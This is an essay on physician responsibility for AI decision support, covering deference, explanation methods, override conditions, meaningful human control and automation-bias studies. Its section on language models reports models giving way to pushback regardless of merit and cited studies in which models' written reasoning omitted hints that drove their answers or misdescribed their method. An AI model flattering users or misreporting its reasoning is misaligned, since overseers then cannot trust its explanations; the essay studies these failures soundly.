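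In *Percentages and reasons*, Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) use a distinction from the theory of knowledge to explain why a success rate is hard to argue with. Seeing rain is first-order evidence that it is raining, while hearing about the rain from a friend is higher-order evidence, because it indicates that the friend has evidence of her own. A physician who hears a colleague's diagnosis can ask for the first-order evidence behind it, such as the pattern of a skin lesion, and dispute it. An opaque system's output comes without such evidence. The system's success rate makes the output more credible, but the physician cannot refute that rate by pointing to features of the lesion.

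A physician can still learn a good deal about disagreements from a percentage. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the system is right in 95% of cases and the physician in 85%. Suppose that the diagnosis is a simple yes or no and that both figures hold for patients like the present one. If the two never err on the same patient, they will disagree in 20 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 15 of them. If the physician errs on the same 5 patients as the system and on 10 others, they will disagree in only 10 cases, and the system will be right in all of them. However much their errors overlap, the system will be right in at least three quarters of the disagreements. Kempt and Nagel are therefore too quick to say that a track record does not apply to disagreements. But a track record cannot show whether the system is right in a particular disagreement.

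A physician often has some idea of how far to trust her own judgement on a given day. She may know that she is tired, that the images come from an unfamiliar scanner, or that the case is a textbook one. She may also have noticed something while examining the patient, such as a change in skin colour, that was never entered into the system, and this would be a strong reason to discount its output. But she usually has no comparable idea of how hard the case is for the system. Herrmann and colleagues mention an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly as a manhole cover with 99% probability, although nobody looking at the picture would have thought it difficult. In some experiments, people predicted some of these strange errors, but Herrmann and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to medicine, partly because the test images varied much more in style than a radiologist's scans do.

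A hospital can give a more informative answer about the system by narrowing the track record it cites. It could work out how often PE-TER was right when it disagreed with the hospital's own physicians, and then how often it was right in disagreements over patients who had bled before. "It has been right in most disagreements over patients with your history" is a much better reply than an overall success rate, because it takes account of something the patient cares about. But the number of similar patients shrinks with every detail the hospital adds, and a figure based on nine people isn't very reliable. Treatment records also rarely show what would have happened under the alternative.

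How much this matters depends on the decision. Funer accepts that accuracy or reliability is often sufficient, and that some patients do not want a long discussion. But he holds that for some medical decisions, perhaps most, the physician must be able to make her reasoning accessible. Otherwise, she has no right to recommend one option over another to someone who is supposed to choose freely. Durán and Jongsma also accept that ethical concerns remain even when an opaque system's results deserve trust, and in *Response to our reviewers* they discuss the worry that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient. A physician may therefore be justified in believing PE-TER's output and still owe the patient a further reason for acting on it.

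### The argument for deference

Deference means adopting the system's output in place of one's own judgement when the two differ. Pozzi and colleagues discuss two versions of the argument for it. Bjerring and Busch (2021) start from the premise that a practitioner ought to form her medical verdict in the way most likely to make it correct. If an AI system is more likely to be correct than she is, she ought to align her verdict with its output. Her practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from doing so, but then she has to justify the exception. Bjerring and Busch do not welcome this conclusion, because they think following it will violate central principles of patient-centred medicine.

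Grote and Berens (2020) consider a more evenly matched case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. Deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable to them because its developers have probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts, and the dermatologist is only one. But they also worry that a physician could be accountable for a diagnosis she cannot evaluate, which is why Herrmann and colleagues cite the paper as a criticism of opaque systems. The two readings are compatible, because it can be sensible to follow advice even when one could not defend its content.

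Pozzi and colleagues briefly object that deference overlooks the clinician's duty to reconstruct the reasons behind a treatment for the patient. Dr Parker's exchange with her patient shows why this objection matters. If Dr Parker has deferred to PE-TER, she can still answer the patient's first question by citing its record. The patient then asks whether the system took the earlier bleeding seriously. Dr Parker may be able to find out whether bleeding was among the inputs, but not whether it was given enough weight. If the patient persuades her that it was not, she can act on this only by ceasing to defer, so under a policy of deferring in every disagreement, a patient's objection could not change the decision.

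This fits the account of authority that Pozzi and colleagues take from the philosopher Arnon Keren. Keren argues that when an authority expresses a belief, others gain a reason to share it and a reason to disregard their other evidence. Disregarding that evidence is often sensible for a layperson who asks an expert, but strange for a physician whose other evidence includes what the patient has just told her.

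Defenders of deference could respond that Dr Parker can defer on only part of the decision. She might accept PE-TER's estimate of the probability that the clot will grow, because the system has data on far more patients than she has seen, and then weigh that probability against the risk of bleeding and the patient's fears. Most of her decision would then rest on reasons about the case, and one part on a reason about the system. Physicians already treat laboratory results in this way. This proposal works best when the output is an estimate that someone can later check. But PE-TER recommends a treatment, so it has already combined the probabilities with some weighting of harms, and Pozzi and colleagues observe that accuracy applies less well to such recommendations.

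Kempt and Nagel object to treating a disagreeing system as just more evidence. They attribute a view of this kind to Braun and colleagues, who hold that the physician's task of balancing uncertain information stays the same whether or not some of it comes from a machine. Kempt and Nagel reply that this would also reduce a colleague's second opinion to mere evidence, although physicians treat it as a full assessment of equal standing. That is a good reason not to use an opaque system in place of a colleague, but it doesn't show that using the system as evidence is wrong, as long as nobody pretends it does a colleague's job.

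Kempt and Nagel also offer an analogy in which a physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that we would not allow the physician simply to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. Many people would still want her to take the diagnosis very seriously, and perhaps to order another test because of it. If she did adopt it, the obvious complaint would be that she could not explain it, and the same complaint would apply if the colleague were alive but refused to talk.

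### What explanation methods supply

Computer scientists have developed methods for explaining the outputs of opaque systems after the fact. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. In outline, LIME would explain a PE-TER output by making many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, for example with better kidney function or without the earlier bleeding, and running PE-TER on each. It would then fit a much simpler model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the real patient. The simple model approximates PE-TER only for records close to this one, but a person can read it. It might show that the position of the clot and the racing heart counted strongly towards the full dose and that the earlier bleeding counted slightly against it.

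This looks a lot like a list of reasons, and Kempt and Nagel grant that such key features come "relatively close" to what we mean by reasons. They still call the result an interpretation, partly because the system has learned which features tend to occur together in its data and was not built to identify causes, and partly because the physician has to use her own assumptions to make sense of the list. Suppose the bleeding has a small weight. Old bleeds may really matter little for patients like this one, or the data may have contained few such patients. It may also be that the physicians who treated them gave the full dose only to those who seemed unusually robust, so that bleeding looks less dangerous in the records than it is. LIME's output is the same in all three cases, so if Dr Parker tells the patient that old bleeds matter little, she is supplying that reason herself.

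Colleagues also leave things unsaid, and listeners have to interpret them. But Dr Parker can ask a colleague which of the three explanations he has in mind, and he can correct her if she has misunderstood him. She can't do this with a table of weights. She can vary the record again and see what happens, but she then has to interpret those results too.

The method can still help her give reasons. If the list shows that the recommendation depended heavily on something irrelevant, such as which scanner the hospital used, she has good reason to reject it and can tell the patient why. If the list draws her attention to a heart rate she had overlooked, she can check it herself. Either way, the explanation leads her to a reason about the case that she can check and defend without it. Kempt and Nagel allow for this when they say an interpretable model may be useful as additional evidence.

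Explanations may also make people more confident without helping them to understand. Pozzi and colleagues cite Babic and colleagues (2021), who doubt that explanations of this kind improve a user's understanding of a system, and work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) which suggests that they can give users a false sense of justification. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) quotes Filippo Santoni de Sio's claim that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with responsibility gaps. But the article itself argues that with decision-support systems, avoiding a gap often depends on whether the user has access to the system's reasons and can understand why it made a recommendation. Santoni de Sio seems right about gaps in general, since some arise from secrecy or a confused division of labour, but the article's position fits better when a physician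 faces a patient's question.

### Language models that argue back

Kempt and Nagel's last complaint about diagnostic AI systems, made in 2022, is that they are not receptive to reasons. A physician can argue with such a system, but it will respond only to its data. If she could adjust how it reads the data, she might keep doing so until the output agreed with her, and the check on her judgement would be lost. In 2021, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* could still call it implausible, or simply strange, to demand answers even from the most sophisticated AI systems.

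People now routinely demand answers from language models. If PE-TER were one, it might respond to Dr Parker's objection by defending the full dose, or by withdrawing the recommendation and proposing a short course. In one sense a withdrawal would refute Kempt and Nagel, because her argument would have changed the output. But to show that it responds to reasons, the model would also have to keep its recommendation when the objection was bad. Language models have a known tendency to give way to users who push back, whether or not the users are right. A physician who kept objecting until the model agreed with her would feel that she had won an argument, but she would be doing what Kempt and Nagel feared she would do with the controls.

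A hospital could test for this by giving the model a set of cases with sound and unsound objections, all stated with equal confidence, and comparing how often each kind changed the recommendation. If only the sound objections did, it would be fair to call the model responsive to reasons in the practical sense that matters to Dr Parker, whether or not it understands them.

Another problem is that the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether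 its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1's about 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning gave different grounds for the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, examined the internal workings of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. That method gives the correct sum, but it was not the one the model had used.

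Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, and neither concerned medical decisions, so their percentages can't be used to predict how a current system would behave in a hospital. They do show that a model can give a clear and sensible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. In Dr Parker's hospital, the equivalent of the professor's hint might be a line in the referral letter saying that the previous doctor wanted the full dose. The model could recommend the full dose because of that line but justify it with three good paragraphs about clots.

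How serious this is depends on what she uses the paragraphs for. If the model writes that a racing heart makes the clot more dangerous, she can check the heart rate and the medical literature. The quality of the argument doesn't depend on whether it produced the recommendation. Once she has checked it and found it convincing, she is no longer deferring to the model, and she can give the argument to the patient as her own reason and defend it against objections. People also misreport why they reached a conclusion, and we can often still assess their arguments.

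If a doctor wants to know whether to trust the model on a point she cannot check, she needs to know what its recommendation depended on, because a recommendation copied from a referral letter adds nothing to the letter. An explanation that leaves out the letter will mislead her, especially if it is well written. She can partly guard against this by removing the previous doctor's opinion from the record and running the model again. If the recommendation changes, she has evidence that it depended on that opinion, which the model's explanation did not mention.

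## When the power to override makes a person responsible

Dr Parker can refuse PE-TER's recommendation. Many people would conclude that she is therefore responsible for the prescription, whether or not she ever thought of refusing. If they are right, a hospital can easily prevent responsibility gaps by giving every system an override button and a named person who can use it.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, defend a careful medical version of this claim. They argue that clinicians must keep authority over AI outputs and responsibility for "recognising and overriding outputs that do not fit the patient's situation". In their view, an AI system cannot take on this responsibility because it cannot make a physician's public commitment to care for the sick. They attach conditions, including that nobody forces automation on clinicians and that outputs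 are traceable and explainable. They also think a clinician can fail in her duty by refusing to use a tool, so if one demonstrably reduces errors in some task, she must justify not using it.

The simpler claim, that the power to override is enough to make a person responsible, depends on the idea that people can be responsible for what they fail to prevent. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is responsible for the death, although she did nothing. In the same way, someone who can stop an AI output but lets it through seems responsible for what follows.

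The argument does rule out "the system recommended it" as a defence for a physician who had the time and knowledge to see that the recommendation was wrong. But the lifeguard is responsible because she saw the swimmer and could reach him. If fog had hidden him, being on duty would not have made her responsible for his death.

The people who would work under such a rule also seem unsure about it. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) report interviews with 11 cardiologists and 20 patients about a system meant to rule out heart disease. They conclude that it is still unclear who can be responsible for such a system and what should happen when a physician disagrees with it.

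### Four conditions for a responsible override

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a person needs in order to oversee an AI system effectively. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they give four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
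- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

On their account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. Fitting intentions are needed only for effective oversight. For example, a racist who oversees a university's admissions system might override it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He would be a terrible overseer, but fully responsible for the rejections.

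An override button can exist even when a condition isn't met. Suppose the hospital changes PE-TER so that it sends its order straight to the pharmacy unless Dr Parker presses "override".

She lacks causal power if pressing the button only sends a note to a department head who routinely confirms the system's order. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace where people ignore the overseer's actions by default. A button that works but appears for only a fraction of a second is no better.

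Epistemic access fails if the button works but the screen shows only the patient's name and the words "full dose". Dr Parker can then stop any order, but only by guessing. The same is true if she can open the full record but has only five seconds to read it. She needs just enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do about it. The order in which she sees information can also be a problem. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see the system's output first tend to notice evidence that agrees with it. One remedy is for Dr Parker to form her own opinion before she sees PE-TER's output.

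A person's self-control can fail even when she has enough time and information. She may be near the end of a long shift, or she may have checked hundreds of orders without finding a mistake. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering. But acting quickly does not by itself remove self-control. They count it as a real decision when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex.

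Finally, the hospital might penalise dissent. Suppose Dr Parker has to write a report after every override but can accept an order with one click. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may avoid overriding when they expect to have no good explanation for it. This is a real danger with an opaque system, because Dr Parker may suspect that a recommendation is wrong without being able to show where the error lies. Having to explain her decisions can also make her more attentive, so the hospital shouldn't just abolish the reports. It could also ask for reasons in a sample of acceptances, so that agreeing with PE-TER is no longer the easy option.

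A penalty for overriding usually leaves Dr Parker responsible, however. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and having to write a report only makes overriding unattractive. If she believes a dose is dangerous and lets it through to avoid paperwork, she is to blame. A threat from the hospital to end her career would be different, because a coercive threat can excuse a person who gives in to it.

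If Dr Parker doesn't meet one of the first three conditions, someone else may still be responsible. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, including whoever puts the system into use. A manager who knows that the override button does nothing, and could get it repaired, meets the conditions himself. There is then no responsibility gap, but the useless button makes Dr Parker look responsible for something that is the manager's responsibility.

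The account is deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, because overseeing a factory robot requires something different from overseeing university admissions. A court or review committee would still have to decide whether five seconds, or thirty, were enough for Dr Parker. But it would at least examine what she could do and know, instead of inferring her responsibility from the presence of a button.

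### Meaningful human control

Even when Dr Parker meets all four conditions, the patient's safety still depends on her catching an error at the last moment. Meaningful human control requires more of the whole arrangement. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a common way to preserve control was to require an operator somewhere in the chain of decisions leading to an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this too loose because the operator often has little information and time, and tends to accept whatever the system proposes.

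In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) develop the slogan "meaningful human control" into a theory by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, a person's belief tracks a fact when she would hold the belief if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It was tracking the snow rather than the animal, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as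 a wolf.

PE-TER could have a similar fault. To track the relevant reasons, it would have to adjust its recommendation to the patient's risk of bleeding and to what matters to the patient, such as the fear of another bleed. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, control in this sense depends more on whether the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons than on a causal link between a person and a machine. The reasons need not be the user's; for example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and their theory does not settle such disagreements.

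Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap in their example of a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training, so nobody meets both parts of the condition.

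The same thing could happen in Dr Parker's hospital. PE-TER's developers might know that it was trained on data from few patients with previous bleeds, but regard every prescription as the physician's responsibility. Dr Parker might have a working override button and accept that she has to answer for the prescription, but believe that PE-TER works equally well for everyone.

Meaningful human control therefore requires more than a veto. A veto lets one person block an output after the system produces it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the right reasons before anyone intervenes, and the tracing condition requires someone to understand the system well enough to know when to worry. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver on board. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* uses the crash to argue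 that tracing requires more than naming the safety driver as the responsible person. The driver must also have the right training, and the system must make it technically feasible for the driver to act.

A veto isn't strictly necessary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a future weapon might be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves each attack. Its commander would have to understand it properly and use it only in the kinds of operation it is suited for. They doubt that present systems and training meet this standard.

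Their example of an override within a larger arrangement comes from aviation. Aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that steer them away from other planes. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, but they can override it, and policies describe when this is warranted, for instance when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system. Before flying, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later cannot avoid a crash, his responsibility traces back to that omission, much as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. If he did check and a mechanic or designer let him down, responsibility may trace back to them.

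On this view, Dr Parker, like the pilot, should have checked before the patient arrived that she would be able to go against PE-TER's advice, and the developers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

On the second part of the tracing condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a weapon may fall outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs. Taken literally, this would let a commander escape responsibility by not feeling responsible. Their definition avoids the problem by including anyone in a position to understand, so a commander who ignored the obvious would still count. But they have good reason to care about the feeling, because people are less likely to try to prevent a bad outcome if they don't think it is up to them.

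### An experiment with a simulated drone

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects this feeling. The 274 participants in their final sample each watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

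A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one of the six actions. In the first nine situations, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

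Participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to it and known less about what was happening. Yet their decisions in the first nine situations had been faster and more accurate. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in felt responsibility, accuracy or speed among the groups with two, four and six actions.

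The participants with one action still had a kind of veto, but they rejected the action in only 22 of roughly 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing could not save the drone. Dr Parker is in a better position, because she can reject the full dose and still monitor the patient or prescribe something else. The experiment therefore applies more to people who can only approve or block a system's action than to physicians who use decision support.

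Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as people still have a meaningful choice. But in their experiment, removing options did not detectably improve people's accuracy unless it left them no meaningful choice. They ask whether a law should require human oversight when it adds nothing to safety and the person cannot be responsible for the result. However, their AI system made no mistakes until the final trial, and the case for oversight is weakest when a system hardly ever makes mistakes. The participants were also not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk.

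The study measured how responsible people felt, which can differ greatly from how responsible they were. In the last situation, no available action could have prevented the crash, so on Sterz and colleagues' account the participants with six actions had no more power to prevent it than those with one. Those with six felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice. A designer could exploit this by giving an overseer two useless options, and she might then sincerely accept the blame for a harm she could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn against the temptation to provide pseudo-choices.

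### When to override and what to do instead

Many guidelines require that a person be able to override medical AI. Pozzi and colleagues quote several, including the American Medical Association's call for a human who can intervene in or override a model's output and the World Health Organization's similar demand for clinicians. Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains a related requirement. Pozzi and colleagues grant that such rules may reduce the risk of AI errors, speed up decisions and make patients more willing to accept the technology. But the rules do not specify when to override. One guideline they quote calls for people to be able to overrule predictions "when necessary" and leaves it to the user to judge when that is. A physician who simply distrusts algorithms could then reject good advice from a reliable system.

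They cite an accident on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park, to show that a human override can do harm. Someone overruled a computerised safety system, and five people were seriously injured. They acknowledge that nobody has documented similar accidents with medical AI, and a single rollercoaster crash is weak evidence of how well physicians override AI.

It would be unreasonable to demand a complete list of occasions for overriding, because if anyone could write one, the developers could build it into the system and there would be less need for a physician's judgement. But the aviation policy shows that a partial list can help, especially if it covers information the system is unlikely to have. A hospital could tell physicians to reconsider PE-TER's recommendation whenever a patient has told them something not in the record or belongs to a group that was rare in the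 test data. From this list, Dr Parker would know when her own judgement is likely to have an advantage, but she would still decide what to prescribe. A review committee could later ask whether she had paid attention to the list.

Pozzi and colleagues also object that override rules offer only a choice between following the system and dismissing it. If Dr Parker settles on the short course of anticoagulation because PE-TER's recommendation made her doubt her own plan, she has given the output some weight without following it. Physicians have made a related complaint in an interview study about decision-support systems, titled *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*.

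This criticism of the guidelines goes a little too far. The wording that Pozzi and colleagues quote does not stop Dr Parker from rejecting the full dose and then prescribing a short course. The objection applies better to the software and the records. If the screen offers only "accept" and "override", the hospital's log will record her short course as an override, as it does the decisions of colleagues who ignored PE-TER altogether. Anyone who later examines the log cannot see that she took the recommendation seriously and changed her mind because of it.

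In a footnote, Pozzi and colleagues concede that their criticism does not apply to every theory of human control. If control means responsiveness to reasons, as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a person should override a system when it fails to reflect the relevant moral reasons of those it affects. Disagreeing with the system isn't enough. This answers much of the complaint about vagueness, because it gives Dr Parker something to look for. The patient's fear of bleeding is a relevant reason, and if PE-TER's recommendation didn't reflect it, she has grounds to override it.

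The criterion is less helpful in choosing what to do instead. Kozlovski argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons, weighed against each other, do not always favour a single course of action. The lung-clot case may well be an example. The patient's fear counts against the full dose but does not determine whether a short course is better than monitoring, and the medical evidence is mixed. Dr Parker will have to choose between the two options, and she can do that responsibly only if the arrangement gives her time to talk to the patient first.

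## How well people override AI in practice

A physician with enough power, knowledge and self-control to reject a wrong AI recommendation may be responsible if she accepts it. But her power to override the AI doesn't necessarily make patients safer, because she can also reject correct recommendations.

### Errors corrected and errors added

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Let *a* be the AI system's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she spoils by overriding them. Without her, the error rate is *a*. With her, it is *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, the errors she misses plus the errors she introduces. Override therefore reduces errors only if

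*a* · *r* > (1 − *a*) · *f*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. She reviews 1,000 cases from a system that is wrong 20% of the time and 1,000 from one that is wrong 5% of the time.

| | System wrong in 20% of cases | System wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors she corrects | 120 | 30 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 40 | 47.5 |
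| Errors after review | 120 | 67.5 |

The same reviewer improves results with the weaker system but worsens them with the stronger one, because the stronger system has fewer errors for her to correct and more correct outputs for her to spoil. She corrects as many outputs as she spoils when the system's error rate is *f*/(*r* + *f*), about 7.7% for her. A reviewer who overrides at random corrects wrong outputs and spoils correct ones at the same rate, so she helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

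The formula counts every error equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. With the stronger system, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and adds 47.5, so her overrides still reduce total harm if the errors she corrects are on average more than about 1.6 times as harmful as those she adds. The example also keeps *r* and *f* fixed, but someone who rarely sees a mistake may check less carefully, and *r* would then fall as the system improved.

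A low *r* may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite other available evidence against it, but sometimes the person has no evidence that would reveal the error. A high *f* means the person often rejects good advice. One possible cause is algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes this as a tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. A general warning to distrust the system could well raise both *r* and *f*, so it may reduce automation bias without reducing errors.

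### Combinations of people and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

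Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When the AI alone was better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46.

The formula explains part of this pattern, since a weaker AI leaves more errors to correct. People's skill at the task also matters. One of the experiments shows the effect of skill separately from that of the AI's accuracy, because the AI was 73% accurate on both of its tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. They must have replaced more than 5% of its correct outputs with wrong answers. When classifying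 pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

The results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks may not be typical of real work. The AI systems were also older than those in use today. As systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and combining people with AI reduced accuracy on tasks of that kind. But an organisation can't always tell beforehand whether its staff or its AI system would do better alone, so "the better of the two" is a demanding standard.

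### Following wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating presented as an AI system's, although the experiment used no working AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the suggestions for the other 40, 12 were wrong.

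Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

With *a* at 30%, the share of wrong suggestions among the 40 mammograms, the formula turns these averages into an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, so only the very experienced group did better than copying, by about one percentage point. The averages don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the correct and incorrect suggestions were on different mammograms, and the 12 with incorrect suggestions may have been harder to rate.

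AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later pilot study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten radiologists read the same cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these images slightly less intently with the tool, but the change was small compared with the drop in detection.

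False alarms had the opposite effect. The tool marked a suspicious area in 14 cases without cancer, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the tool, against 21% without it. A reader can examine a marked area and dismiss it, but she has no particular place to check when the tool misses a cancer. False alarms can still mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. For scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times.

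Language models can mislead physicians in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

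Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors added scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about 28 points. The course and the freedom to ignore the model did not prevent this loss. The trial had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

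The researchers planted these errors, so the result depends less on ChatGPT-4o's accuracy than it would if they had tested the model's own diagnoses. A newer model would presumably make fewer errors, but its remaining errors could be just as persuasive.

### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Bail judges decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. By law, they may consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. From 2016 to early 2020, judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The tool was simple by today's standards and added up points for factors such as prior convictions and age at first arrest. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who overrode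 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

These overrides are hard to evaluate because a strict judge will usually see less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she is bad at predicting who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead.

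Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges by a nearly random rota, so different judges dealt with similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and misconduct among the people they released indicates how the whole group would have behaved. Where no judge was lenient enough, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges.

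The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of the usual rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

Better and worse judges had similar years of experience and used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of its working paper, shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points after such a case. In a survey, the worse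 judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

These findings apply to medicine only with some caution. The judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted more than five minutes, while a physician can examine and question her patient. A physician also has more than one legitimate aim. If Dr Parker withholds the drug because her patient fears another bleed, and the clot then grows, her decision may have been right even though the outcome was bad.

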